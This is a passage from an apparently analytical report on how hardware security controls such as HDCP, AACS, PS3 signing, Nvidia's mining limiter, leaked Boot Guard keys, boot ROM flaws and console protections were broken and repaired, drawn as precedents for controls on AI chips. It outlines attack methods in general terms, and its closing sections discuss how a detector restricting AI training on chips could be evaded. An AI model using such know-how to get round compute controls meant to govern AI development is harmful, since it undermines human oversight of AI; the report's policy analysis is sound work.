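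Rolf Blom described a scheme very similar to HDCP's in the 1980s and recognised straight away that users could pool their keys. But HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 gates, which ruled out the standard public-key methods of the time. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design would have fitted in under 30,000. Philips made a similar saving in circuit size with the MIFARE Classic.

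They recommended abandoning HDCP. About five years later, *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, observed that the warning had apparently not changed Hollywood's plans. In September 2010, somebody posted the master key online. It isn't clear whether they had computed it from devices or obtained it from an insider, but Intel tested it and confirmed that it was genuine.

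Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Intel disagreed. In a statement that TechSpot reported, it said that several hundred licensees would go on using the system and that it could take legal action against anyone who sold a device based on the key. According to iClarified, an Intel spokesman also told reporters that using the key would mean building it into silicon. That claim concerns *m*, because a DeCSS user needed only a download, while an HDCP pirate needed hardware in the cable's path. The claim was true, but the need for hardware gave little protection, since in 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany built a working interceptor around a programmable circuit board that cost about €200.

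Intel was right that little changed in the shops. Large manufacturers kept their licences, and the master key didn't produce a wave of piracy, probably because film pirates already had easier sources than the cable, so *V* was small. That would also explain why nine years passed between the warning and the leak, even though the cost of an attack was never more than modest. Those nine years are a poor reason to trust the same design with something that people want more.

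### KeeLoq

Many car and garage remotes use KeeLoq, a cipher that the South African company Nanoteq designed in the mid-1980s and later sold to the American chip maker Microchip. Each remote has its own 64-bit key, which the receiver usually computes from the remote's serial number and a manufacturer key. The manufacturer key is the same in every receiver the manufacturer sells. This arrangement lets customers add a new remote without typing in a key, but it also puts a copy of the shared secret in every customer's receiver.

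Details of the cipher leaked in 2006. The next year, researchers in Leuven and Israel found a mathematical attack that needed about 65,536 responses from a remote and days of computing. In March 2008 a group at Ruhr University Bochum extracted the manufacturer key by measuring a receiver's power consumption. With that key, they could copy a remote after overhearing two of its messages from up to 100 metres away.

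Discovering the manufacturer key cut *m* from days of work on each remote to a few moments of listening, but only for that manufacturer's products. To open another brand's doors, an attacker would have to extract another key. Sharing a key across one brand is therefore less dangerous than sharing it across an industry, as CSS in effect did.

Microchip already sold a version that mixed a 60-bit random seed into each remote's key. Finding the seed would take around 1,000 days on a specialised code-breaking machine, which raises *m* again. Microchip later introduced a new generation with AES and a timer instead of KeeLoq's own cipher. Owners of old receivers have to replace them to benefit from either change.

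### The PlayStation 3 signing key

Each Sony PlayStation 3 (PS3) had its own keys and checked signatures on its software. The consoles held only the public half of Sony's signing key, so attacking the hardware should not have revealed the private half. On 29 December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced at a hacker conference in Berlin that it had the private half, as Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010) reported.

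Sony had made a mistake in signing. Its method, ECDSA, is a widely used and sound standard. For each signature the signer picks a secret random number *k* and computes

*s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*,

where *h* is the hash of the program, *d* is the private key, and *r* is a number that depends only on *k*. The division follows the rules of arithmetic modulo a large prime. Anyone with the signed program can see *s*, *r* and *h*. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, which is not enough to find either.

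If the signer reuses *k*, a second signature provides a second equation with the same two unknowns, and solving the two equations gives the private key. According to SiliconANGLE (2011), Sony hadn't randomised the value. Two signed programs that Sony had distributed to customers were therefore enough to calculate the key. A manufacturer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle in choosing its algorithm and still lose the key through a single coding error.

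The key then opened every console that accepted its signatures, even though each console also had its own keys. In their conference listing, bushing and colleagues, who presented under pseudonyms, put sales at more than 35 million consoles. Although no device contains the private key in a signing system, it is a shared secret because every device accepts whatever is signed with it.

Sony could not make consoles reject the old key, because the games people already owned were signed with it. It introduced new keys in a firmware update in January 2011 and also sued the hackers. But the update protected only the consoles that installed it, and owners who wanted to run their own software had good reason to avoid installing it.

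In the slides for *Console Hacking 2010*, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) disputed that the four years since the PS3 went on sale in 2006 counted as a success for its security. They argued that the console had lasted because Sony let owners install Linux on it, and that hackers needed only about 12 months once Sony began to remove the option. By their reckoning, hackers also took 12 months to break into the Xbox 360, four months for the original Xbox and 11 days for the iPhone. In terms of the cost model, Linux kept *V* low for the people most able to break the console. The group had an obvious interest in making this argument, and one console can't prove it, but it fits what happened with pay-TV cards after *Star Trek*.

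### Separate keys and revocation on Blu-ray

The successor to CSS was the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which the industry used for Blu-ray and its short-lived rival, HD DVD. Having learned from DeCSS, its designers assumed that some players' keys would leak and planned to block those players from playing new discs.

Revoking one player is difficult because a disc has no way to check which players are still authorized. The disc must fail in the revoked player but work in every other one, including players that haven't been built yet. *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the specification from the system's licensing body, AACS LA, offers a rather elegant solution.

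In a simplified system with only four players, A, B, C and D, the licensing body creates a special key for each player. It then gives each player secrets that let it compute the other three players' special keys but not its own. To exclude C, the licensing body encrypts the disc's media key (which leads to the key for the film) under C's special key. A, B and D can compute that key and play the disc, but C can't.

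Excluding several players at once requires a more complex tree of keys, since a revoked A could otherwise use C's special key. On average, a disc needs 1.28 encrypted copies of the media key for each revoked player, at 16 bytes a copy, so 1,000 revocations take up only about 20 kilobytes. The scheme supports about two billion players, and each can work out what it needs from the few hundred keys it stores.

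The first serious attacks came within about a year of the format's launch. Attackers had been decrypting individual discs since the end of 2006, and in February 2007 somebody using the name Arnezami published a processing key, one of the intermediate keys that a player computes on the way to the media key. The system had billions of possible keys, and discs could have used different sets of processing keys. But every disc then on sale used the same 512, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), so the one published key could be used to decrypt all of them.

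A compromised player's own keys followed later that month. The attackers got their keys from PC film-playing software, which keeps them in memory that the PC's owner can inspect. AACS is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to get a key out of a chip, but much better evidence about revocation, which works the same way wherever the key came from.

The specification allows a manufacturer to give each player its own keys or share one set among many players. Revoking a popular program's keys outright would have punished all its law-abiding users, so in April AACS LA announced that it was expiring the old keys and that customers could get new ones through an online update. The programs' makers also had to rearrange their software so that attackers couldn't extract the new keys by repeating the same steps. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) attributes most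 of the delay to this work, since issuing new keys is quick.

Discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the player's keys appeared. The licence entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice before a revocation, which made a faster response difficult. Customers who got the discs early found that the leaked keys did not work on them.

The recovery didn't last until the release date. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and held it back until the licensing body had dealt with the others. On 23 May someone posted a new processing key in a comment on one of Princeton's posts.

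### What revocation could and couldn't restore

Revocation, which had no working equivalent in CSS, restored protection to future discs, at least against the keys it covered. It also forced attackers to keep finding new keys, so they incurred *F* repeatedly.

Revocation could not protect discs that people already owned, because the leaked keys decrypt the film on them and nobody can change the discs remotely. It also could not recall copies that had already been made. Revocation is much more useful for a control on a continuing service, such as a television channel, than for one that protects a file, because yesterday's broadcast is worth less to a pirate than today's.

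To revoke a leaked key, the authority must also find out which key it is. This is easy if the attacker publishes the key. If the attacker keeps it secret but decrypts discs for other people on request, the authority can submit a specially made disc header that only half of all players could open, see whether the attacker decrypts it, and repeat the test on the remaining suspects. With two billion possible players, about 31 such tests would identify a single key, provided the attacker answered honestly. This method fails if the attacker decrypts discs in private and shares only the films. AACS included a way of marking films so that a copy would point to the player that made it, but nobody at Princeton had seen a disc that used it by February 2007.

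Princeton CITP also modelled how much of the value of protection the studios could keep. Suppose attackers need *C* days on average to break another player, and a film earns most of its money within *L* days of release. If both sides use their best strategies, the studios keep roughly *C*/(*C* + *L*) of what perfect protection would have earned them. With *L* at three months, they keep about 19% if *C* is three weeks and 67% if *C* is six months.

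The post's estimates of weeks for *C* and months for *L* were guesses made without good data, and the leaks of 2007 are too few to settle the question. The model also assumes that the authority can revoke a key as soon as attackers use it, so a 90-day notice period would leave the studios with less. The ratio also applies to other controls. If the protected thing keeps its value for three years and attackers need six months for each new break, the formula gives only 14%, even though six months is a respectable time for a device to resist attack.

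### The weakest genuine device

SlySoft could use a key from any player that the authority hadn't revoked, since a disc opens for all of them. If one manufacturer spent heavily on protecting its keys, that didn't help the studios as long as a rival was careless with its own. For an attacker who can choose among devices, *F* is the cost of breaking the one that is cheapest to break and still works.

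Adding more kinds of device makes this worse. Suppose 20 models are in use and each has a 5% chance of a cheap break in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 survive the year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The authority therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one cheap break that year, even though each model looks quite safe on its own. Old models count too, and some may no longer receive maintenance.

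The same applies to attestation if a verifier accepts a signed statement from any genuine chip. An attacker who extracts the key from one chip, as researchers have done with some server processors, can then use it to sign for a thousand impostors as easily as for one. This makes *m* nearly zero, even though the manufacturer has given every chip its own key, as the cost model recommends.

Whether separate keys keep *m* high depends on how much the verifier lets one key do. A verifier can tie each key to one named customer, as a bank does with its cards, reject an identity that appears in two places at once, or encrypt data for a specific chip so that no other key can decrypt it. All of these need a record of which chip should be where, and a disc in an offline player cannot check such a record.

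A verifier can also refuse the weaker models. This raises the cost of the cheapest remaining break, but it locks out every honest owner of those models. AACS LA faced the same choice in 2007 with the PC programs. It revoked the old keys only after users could get an update, and during the months it waited, the leaked keys decrypted every disc on sale.

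## Leaked vendor software and Nvidia's mining limiter

The DVD and Blu-ray keys came from players customers had bought. But a restriction can also depend on things the vendor keeps private, such as unreleased software and the keys that sign its updates. If any of these leaks, the restriction can fail without an attack on the chip. Nvidia lost control of such material twice within a year, after it tried to stop people from using its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency.

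### How the limiter worked

Until September 2022, people could mine Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, by computing hashes. Their computers tried one input after another, and whoever found a suitable hash earned new coins. A graphics card's income therefore depended on its hash rate, the number of hashes it could compute per second. In early 2021 Nvidia's best card could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021), an article on the hardware site AnandTech. Miners bought cards by the pallet, and gamers often couldn't find any.

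On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* explained that the card's driver, the program an operating system uses to control it, would recognise mining and slow it down. Nvidia later called this Lite Hash Rate (LHR). It also introduced separate mining processors without display outputs, partly to protect its own sales. Miners had flooded the market with used cards after the previous boom, which hurt Nvidia's sales, and gamers wouldn't buy a second-hand card that can't drive a screen.

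Ethereum mining was easy to recognise. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, describes it as almost entirely random memory access, unlike a game or most other computing. Miners couldn't disguise it by switching to another algorithm, because every computer on the network had to use the same one. The limiter also checked for signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor attached or an unusually narrow connection to the motherboard.

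Nvidia at first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* recounts that the company then reworded this to say that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver. Nvidia attributed this to a "secure handshake" between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. In practice, the card seems to have checked that Nvidia had signed the driver and firmware. This would stop a miner from editing the limiter out of a driver, but it would not stop Nvidia from signing a driver without the limiter.

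### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. By 16 March two hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, had found that a new test driver, version 470.05, let it mine at full speed. Nvidia admitted that the driver contained code meant for internal development and withdrew the driver. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the withdrawal came too late. The driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date, and Nvidia couldn't stop people from sharing copies.

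Smith estimated that an unlocked 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit. Lifting the limit was therefore worth roughly $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year if mining stayed that profitable, on a card that listed for $329. The driver did less damage than it could have because it ran only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux, and because some of the other checks, such as the one on the motherboard connection, still worked.

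Nvidia's fix applied only to newly made cards, so people who already had a 3060 could keep using the leaked driver, 470.05. From mid-May, new 3060s required driver 466.27 or later, which ruled out 470.05 because Nvidia had built it earlier, despite its higher number. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had burned a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject old firmware, and that the new firmware rejected old drivers.

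Later that month Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote for the company in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter would not apply to cards people had already bought. Nvidia could hardly have limited those cards, since their owners could have kept their existing drivers. Nvidia left out its top model, the RTX 3090, which appealed less to miners because at $1,500 it took longer to pay for itself.

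### The miners' own workarounds

Independent programmers began to get around the limiter that summer. On 15 August 2021 the developers of NBMiner, a mining program, released a version that restored about 70% of the full hash rate on LHR cards, on both Windows and Linux. The changelog, which Wccftech reproduced, describes a setting for the target percentage, with 68 as the default on some cards. This suggests that the developers had found a way of mining that the limiter only partly detected, rather than removing the limiter from the driver, and that the secure handshake therefore did not protect against their method.

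On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a large mining-software company, announced that it had restored the full mining rate. An earlier "unlocker" had turned out to be malware, but Tom's Hardware confirmed in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* that this one worked. An RTX 3080 Ti went from about 80 million hashes a second to over 110 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. NiceHash's program ran only on Windows, but NBMiner's developers released a full unlock for Linux at almost the same time.

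Two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the 3080, had a third version of the limiter, which lasted slightly longer. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported on 19 May that NiceHash had recovered most of their mining speed too.

| Cards | On sale from | Share of full rate recovered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTX 3060s | February 2021 | 100% in some configurations | under 3 weeks |
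| LHR 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 | late May 2021 | about 70% | under 3 months |
| LHR 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 | late May 2021 | 100% | just under a year |
| RTX 3050 and 12 GB 3080 | early 2022 | 90% | under 5 months |

The second version lasted a year, but that overstates how well it worked, because miners had most of their speed back for nine months of that time. On the 3080 Ti, the full unlock added only about 38% to the rate TechSpot had previously given for the card.

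### Did the Lapsus$ theft help?

Between the partial and full workarounds, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) dates the attack to 23 February 2022. The group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data and demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* reported that on 1 March the group threatened to publish Nvidia's chip design files unless the company also made its drivers open source. Nvidia kept the limiter and said it didn't expect the incident to disrupt its business.

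Lapsus$ published some of the material. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) describes an 18.8 GB archive, mostly source code, which the group said included code for the limiter. The group also offered to sell a finished bypass for $1 million, according to TechRadar's *Hackers demanding million-dollar prize for leaked Nvidia GPU mining bypass*. PC Gamer could not confirm that the bypass existed. The group apparently hadn't published one by the time the police arrested several suspected members, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

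The theft can't explain the 470.05 driver, which Nvidia itself had released eleven months earlier, or NBMiner's 70% workaround, which came out six months before the theft. It could explain the full unlock, which appeared about ten weeks after the archive. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* treats the timing as suspicious because two rival teams succeeded almost at once, and raises the possibility that they were in contact with each other or had help from Nvidia. Stolen source code would also fit that timing, as would one team quickly copying the other. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia’s RTX 30 LHR GPUs* notes that NiceHash never explained its method.

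It is therefore unknown whether the theft contributed, but it can't have contributed much. On the main LHR cards it accounts for at most the last 30% of the hash rate, and only from May until 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. That change to Ethereum's rules made the cards much less attractive to miners, which the limiter had not done.

In October Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted this as an attempt to clear old stock. That seems unlikely, because mining was far from profitable even without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested the new driver on a surviving offshoot of Ethereum, and the hash rate rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second, still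 far too low to make a profit.

### Losing source code and losing a signing key

Leaked source code gives an attacker the information that reverse engineering would eventually produce, but sooner and with the programmers' comments. A signature check designed on Kerckhoffs's principle should remain secure after a leak, because it depends only on the signing key staying secret. A detector like Nvidia's is more vulnerable because it has no key. It looks for a list of signs of mining, and a miner who knows the list can try to avoid showing them.

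A stolen signing key lets an outsider impersonate the vendor, as Sony's key did on the PS3. The thief doesn't need to find a flaw in the product, because its checks work as designed.

Along with code, Lapsus$ released some signing keys and two of the certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the certificates were valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018. Windows still accepted some drivers with expired certificates, under an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Within days of the 2022 leak, researchers had found a password-stealing tool and a remote-control program for hijacking PCs, both with Nvidia's signature.

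Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* points out that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after somebody notices and reports the abuse. Still, Windows PCs receive regular updates, so Microsoft could at least send out the revocation. There is no public sign that Lapsus$ also got the keys Nvidia's cards use to check their firmware. That would have been much worse for Nvidia, because a miner could then have signed firmware without the limiter.

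### The MSI leak

A theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, did expose keys of that more serious kind. A group called Money Message broke into the company in the spring of 2023 and demanded $4 million. MSI didn't pay, and in May the group began publishing what it had stolen.

The files included private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, a form of secure boot for PCs. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) explains how Boot Guard uses them. The PC's manufacturer burns the hash of its root public key into fuses in the chipset. The matching private key signs a short file that contains the hash of a second public key. The second private key signs another file, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware. Both private keys leaked from MSI, so anyone can now build a valid chain from the fuses to their own firmware.

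Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* and most other press reports say that the leak exposed Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products. Binarly's own article two months later says 166, which may be a later count or a misprint. The thieves also published keys for signing firmware updates for 57 products. Both kinds of key leaked for all 57, according to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images* (2023). On those machines, someone with administrator rights could install altered firmware through the normal update process, and it would survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the hard drive. Other researchers had already used the leaked keys to install modified firmware on an MSI machine.

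MSI can't easily withdraw the Boot Guard keys because the fuses are permanent. PCs it has already sold will keep trusting the old root key, and MSI must keep using that key for its own updates to run on them. Binarly concluded that revoking such keys takes years and is sometimes impossible by design. MSI could in principle replace the update-signing keys through an update, but this would protect only the customers who installed it.

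The damage may extend beyond MSI. Each manufacturer is supposed to generate its own Boot Guard keys, but Binarly found that Intel and Supermicro devices used a key that had leaked from a Lenovo supplier in September 2022. Intel said some manufacturers had shipped products with the example keys from its reference code. Binarly sells tools for finding such problems, so it has some interest in making them sound serious, and Supermicro told PC Gamer that the MSI breach didn't affect its products. But Intel's statement supports Binarly's finding that different companies' products shared a key.

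MSI had stored its keys alongside its source code, so the thieves got both. Binarly says this is common, partly because many signing tools expect to read the private key from an ordinary file. A developer at Aaeon, a subsidiary of ASUS, even put keys that unlock debugging functions in a public GitHub repository. A company can avoid this by keeping its signing keys in a tamper-resistant module, like those banks use, which signs files on request but doesn't release the keys.

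The industry has been slow to learn this. In March 2025 Thierry Laurion, a firmware developer, told Binarly about a possible leak from Clevo, another Taiwanese computer maker. Boot Guard private keys were in a firmware update package, along with user manuals and internal tools, so nobody had to break into Clevo's network to get them.

### How far the limiter is a precedent for AI chips

Some proposals for AI chips would also restrict what a chip may compute, and Nvidia would have to build many of the controls, so its mining limiter is an obvious precedent. Billy Tallis remarked in a comment on Smith and Cutress's article that the hard part was knowing when to apply the lock, rather than making it secure. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because it was a single fixed algorithm with a distinctive use of memory. AI training has no such fixed form, its developers can rewrite their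 software whenever they like, and much of the arithmetic is the same as in permitted work. A detector for AI training would therefore probably make more mistakes and be easier to fool.

The limiter was also cheap to attack, because anyone could buy a $329 card and experiment on it at home. A successful workaround was a free download that worked on every card of the same type. Data-centre chips cost far more and fewer people own them, which should slow down amateurs. But the reward for unlocking one is also larger, and governments may want to unlock AI chips too.

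Nvidia had little reason to keep defending the limiter. It was selling every card it could make, to miners or to gamers, and a failure led only to some embarrassment and a new batch of firmware. Smith and Cutress doubted from the start that the limiter would last, for much the same reason that software copy protection rarely does. A company that faced fines or the loss of an export licence would presumably take more care over which drivers it signed. It could also put an expiry date on every test driver, or make each one work only on particular cards. Either measure would have contained the March 2021 mistake, though probably neither would have stopped NBMiner, whose workaround doesn't seem to have needed a special driver.

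## Whether a control can be repaired after the chip is sold

Nvidia's fix for the first RTX 3060s protected only cards made later. Other makers have sometimes repaired a control on devices customers already owned. Whether a maker can do this depends on which part of the control failed.

### What the maker can still change

Rules on the maker's servers are the easiest to change. If a console must log in for online play, the maker can ban a modified one the same day without the owner's cooperation. The maker can also add a leaked key to a revocation list, but, as with Blu-ray, this takes effect only when the list reaches the devices that check it.

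Firmware updates can fix a flaw in a device, but owners can decline them, as some did on the PS3. Console makers therefore block anyone running old firmware from playing online, and often from playing new games. They also have to stop owners from reinstalling earlier versions, which still have valid signatures. Usually, each important update burns a fuse, and the device rejects any version older than the fuses allow. Microsoft did this on the Xbox 360, but attackers still got an old, vulnerable version to run by measuring how long the console took to reject wrong check values.

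If the security is in a removable card, the operator can replace even the circuits, but it has to make and post millions of cards. In most other products, nobody can replace the boot ROM, the keys in the fuses or the circuits that encrypt memory. A weakness in Intel's server memory encryption will therefore last as long as the processors that contain it.

A maker could avoid permanent flaws in the boot ROM by putting the same code in rewritable memory. But then anyone who controlled the updates could replace the root of trust, the code that checks everything else. That could be a thief with stolen signing keys like MSI's, or a government with power over the maker. Most designers compromise by making permanent only a small program that checks the next one, and leaving the rest replaceable.

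### The Tegra X1

The boot ROM in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the main chip of the Nintendo Switch, checked the next program and also included a recovery mode for loading software over USB when the normal software was damaged. Recovery mode was supposed to run only signed software, but the boot ROM let the connected computer choose how much data to copy into memory, and it received the data before checking the signature. An attacker could therefore overwrite the boot ROM's working memory and take control. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, explained that this happened before the chip locked away its secrets, so the attacker could also read the keys in the chip's fuses.

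The attack was cheap but required physical access to the device's USB connection, and the attacker had to repeat it every time the console started. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2018) confirmed that the flaw was not exploitable over the internet. Temkin believed that the flaw affected every Tegra chip released before the Tegra X2, but NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, refers only to "some" Tegra processors released before 2016.

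Several groups found the flaw independently. Temkin's team planned to publish in June 2018, or sooner if someone else released an attack, because a group called Team Xecuter was already advertising a commercial product that seemed to use the same or an equivalent flaw. The PS3 hackers fail0verflow had also found it and given Google, whose Android devices often used Tegra chips, 90 days' notice. Two days before that period ended in April, someone else published the flaw, according to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*.

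Researchers usually give notice so that the maker can repair its products before attackers learn about the flaw. More notice would have helped Nintendo change its production line but would not have fixed the consoles it had already sold. Nvidia had provided for small corrections, called ipatches, which the factory writes into fuses and the boot ROM applies when it starts. Temkin found that the factory blocked access to those fuses before shipping the console. Nvidia presumably wanted this because an owner who could write ipatches might be able to use one to remove the signature check.

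Nintendo used ipatches on new consoles. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported in July, less than three months after the attack was published, that the hacker SciresM had heard of consoles in shops that resisted it. PC Perspective's *Thou Shalt Not Have Unapproved Fun On Thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo couldn't load the corrections onto consoles it had already sold, which numbered nearly 20 million by Nintendo's figures. Total sales later passed 150 million, so roughly one in eight Switches had the flaw. In 2020, Team Xecuter began selling a chip for newer Switches, but the buyer had to open the console and solder it in.

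Nintendo's servers still worked as a control on the older consoles. SciresM warned that people who played pirated games online could be banned, because Nintendo could check whether a game's signed licence belonged to that console and account. Someone who copied games and stayed offline ran little risk of a ban. fail0verflow also noted that an owner could start Linux from a separate memory card without leaving traces that Nintendo's existing software could detect.

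Cisco, which used the Tegra X1 in some of its products, could do more. It released updates that permanently disabled the way into recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code was still in the chip, but an attacker could no longer reach it. The updates probably also made damaged equipment harder to recover. This approach worked for Cisco because its customers wanted protection from other people. Many Switch owners who knew about the flaw wanted to use it, so they would have declined a similar update.

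In 2019 a researcher, Triszka Balázs, found another serious Tegra flaw, this time in Nvidia's bootloader, which runs after the boot ROM. 3DTested's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* quotes his claim that the flaw "completely defeats secure boot". The Switch used a different bootloader and wasn't affected. According to Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2019), customers with affected development boards could install a software update. The boot ROM flaw and the bootloader flaw both let unsigned code run, but Nvidia could repair only the bootloader, because it was in rewritable memory.

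### checkm8

On 27 September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX released checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. These chips were in every iPhone from the 4S of 2011 to the 8 and X of 2017, as well as many iPads, so hundreds of millions of devices were vulnerable. Researchers later showed that the attack also worked on the T2 security chip in Macs. As with the Tegra flaw, the attacker needed a USB connection to the device and lost control when it restarted.

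Apple had fixed the boot ROM in the A12, which went on sale a year before checkm8 came out. It had also fixed the same mistake in iBoot, which it could update. axi0mX said he noticed the iBoot fix in a test version of iOS in the summer of 2018, and that it led him to the boot ROM flaw. An update can therefore disclose a flaw that remains in code the maker can't update. Apple could hardly have avoided this, since leaving iBoot unfixed would have been worse for everyone with a newer phone.

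The phones' other protections limited the damage. A thief could run his own software on a stolen iPhone, but most of the files were encrypted under keys that depended on both the passcode and the Secure Enclave's unique ID. The Enclave had its own boot ROM, which checkm8 did not attack. In 2020 other researchers announced a flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM on some of the same chips. In iOS 14, Apple changed the Enclave's software so that on some affected phones it would not decrypt the owner's files if the phone had started in recovery mode. This made an attack through the phone's main boot ROM less useful, at least on phones without the Enclave flaw, although the flaw in the main boot ROM remained.

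The Tegra and Apple flaws were both in USB recovery code, which lets technicians repair a device's software. Makers put this code in the boot ROM because it has to work when all the replaceable software is damaged. But handling USB messages is much more complicated than checking a signature, and the boot ROM has to do it before verifying that the sender can be trusted. Because the boot ROM can't be changed after manufacture, neither flaw could be repaired in chips already sold.

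### DirecTV's cards

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, was in a better position because its access control was on a smartcard that plugged into the receiver. The satellite sent everyone the same encrypted signal, and the card controlled which channels the receiver could decrypt. Pirates bought or borrowed genuine cards and rewrote their memory to unlock every channel.

DirecTV could also write to the cards by satellite, though the pirates usually had a fix within days. In late 2000 it began sending a series of small updates that seemed to do nothing. Receivers wouldn't show any channels unless the card had the updates, so pirates added them to their own cards. According to accounts that circulated among the pirates, the updates eventually formed a working program.

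On the evening of 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV used this program to find modified cards and write to their write-once memory. Those cards then got stuck in a loop whenever they started up, while paying customers noticed nothing. Press reports gave a figure of about 100,000 disabled cards, and the pirates claimed a 98% success rate. Neither figure is reliable, since DirecTV couldn't count the cards and the pirates had only impressions from their forums.

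This was an unusually thorough repair, but it did not fix the card's design. Pirates soon sold a small circuit board that sat between the card and the receiver and got the card past the damaged section. The repair also affected only the H card, and people were also pirating the next generation, the HU card.

DirecTV eventually had to replace the cards. It had already moved from its original F card to the H card in the mid-1990s, and to the HU card in 1999. In 2002 it introduced a fourth generation, the P4, and by about 2004 it had stopped serving the H and HU cards. This ended piracy with the old cards, because even a perfect copy of one no longer decrypted anything.

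The P4's design also leaked, at least in part. In 2002 Igor Serebryany, a student working for a document-copying firm, took confidential papers about the card from a lawsuit and sent them to pirate websites. Prosecutors said that DirecTV had spent about $25 million developing the card. Pirates had broken the earlier H and HU cards after working out the designs themselves, but no public break of the P4 followed the leak. It is unclear how useful the papers were, but the case shows that a control can keep working after a leak.

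Development cost a little over $2 for each of DirecTV's roughly 11 million subscribers, and making and posting the cards cost extra. This was cheap compared with replacing all their receivers. DirecTV could also take its time, because few people wanted last month's programmes.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft couldn't replace the processors in consoles it had already sold, so for the Xbox One it tried to make the part of the system that couldn't be changed after sale very hard to break. The console went on sale in November 2013 and had no known hardware break until March 2026.

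Microsoft had strong reasons to spend money on this. It sold consoles at a loss and made the money back on games, so piracy threatened the whole business. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk by Tony Chen, an engineer on the Xbox team, who said the team treated the console's owner as the attacker. It wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, which corresponds to keeping *F*/*n* + *m* above *V* in the cost model. The team did not try to stop someone willing to spend thousands of dollars on a chip laboratory.

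The Xbox One's designers trusted only the main processor chip, because its features were too small to alter cheaply. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explained that the console treated everything it read from its flash storage, hard drive and even working memory as untrusted, since an owner could connect a device to the circuit board and change the data on its way to the processor. Earlier consoles had often fallen to modchips, small circuits that owners soldered to the board to do this. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, blame such attacks on implementation errors and poor security architecture, the second of which the Xbox One fixed, rather than on a lack of ways to detect tampering with the board.

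In the Xbox One, a separate security processor inside the main chip controlled start-up. It made each key available only at the stage that needed it, then locked it away. It also used fuses to revoke old software and stop owners from reinstalling it. Microsoft could replace everything that ran after the boot ROM. According to RE//verse's summary of a conference talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys also changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next.

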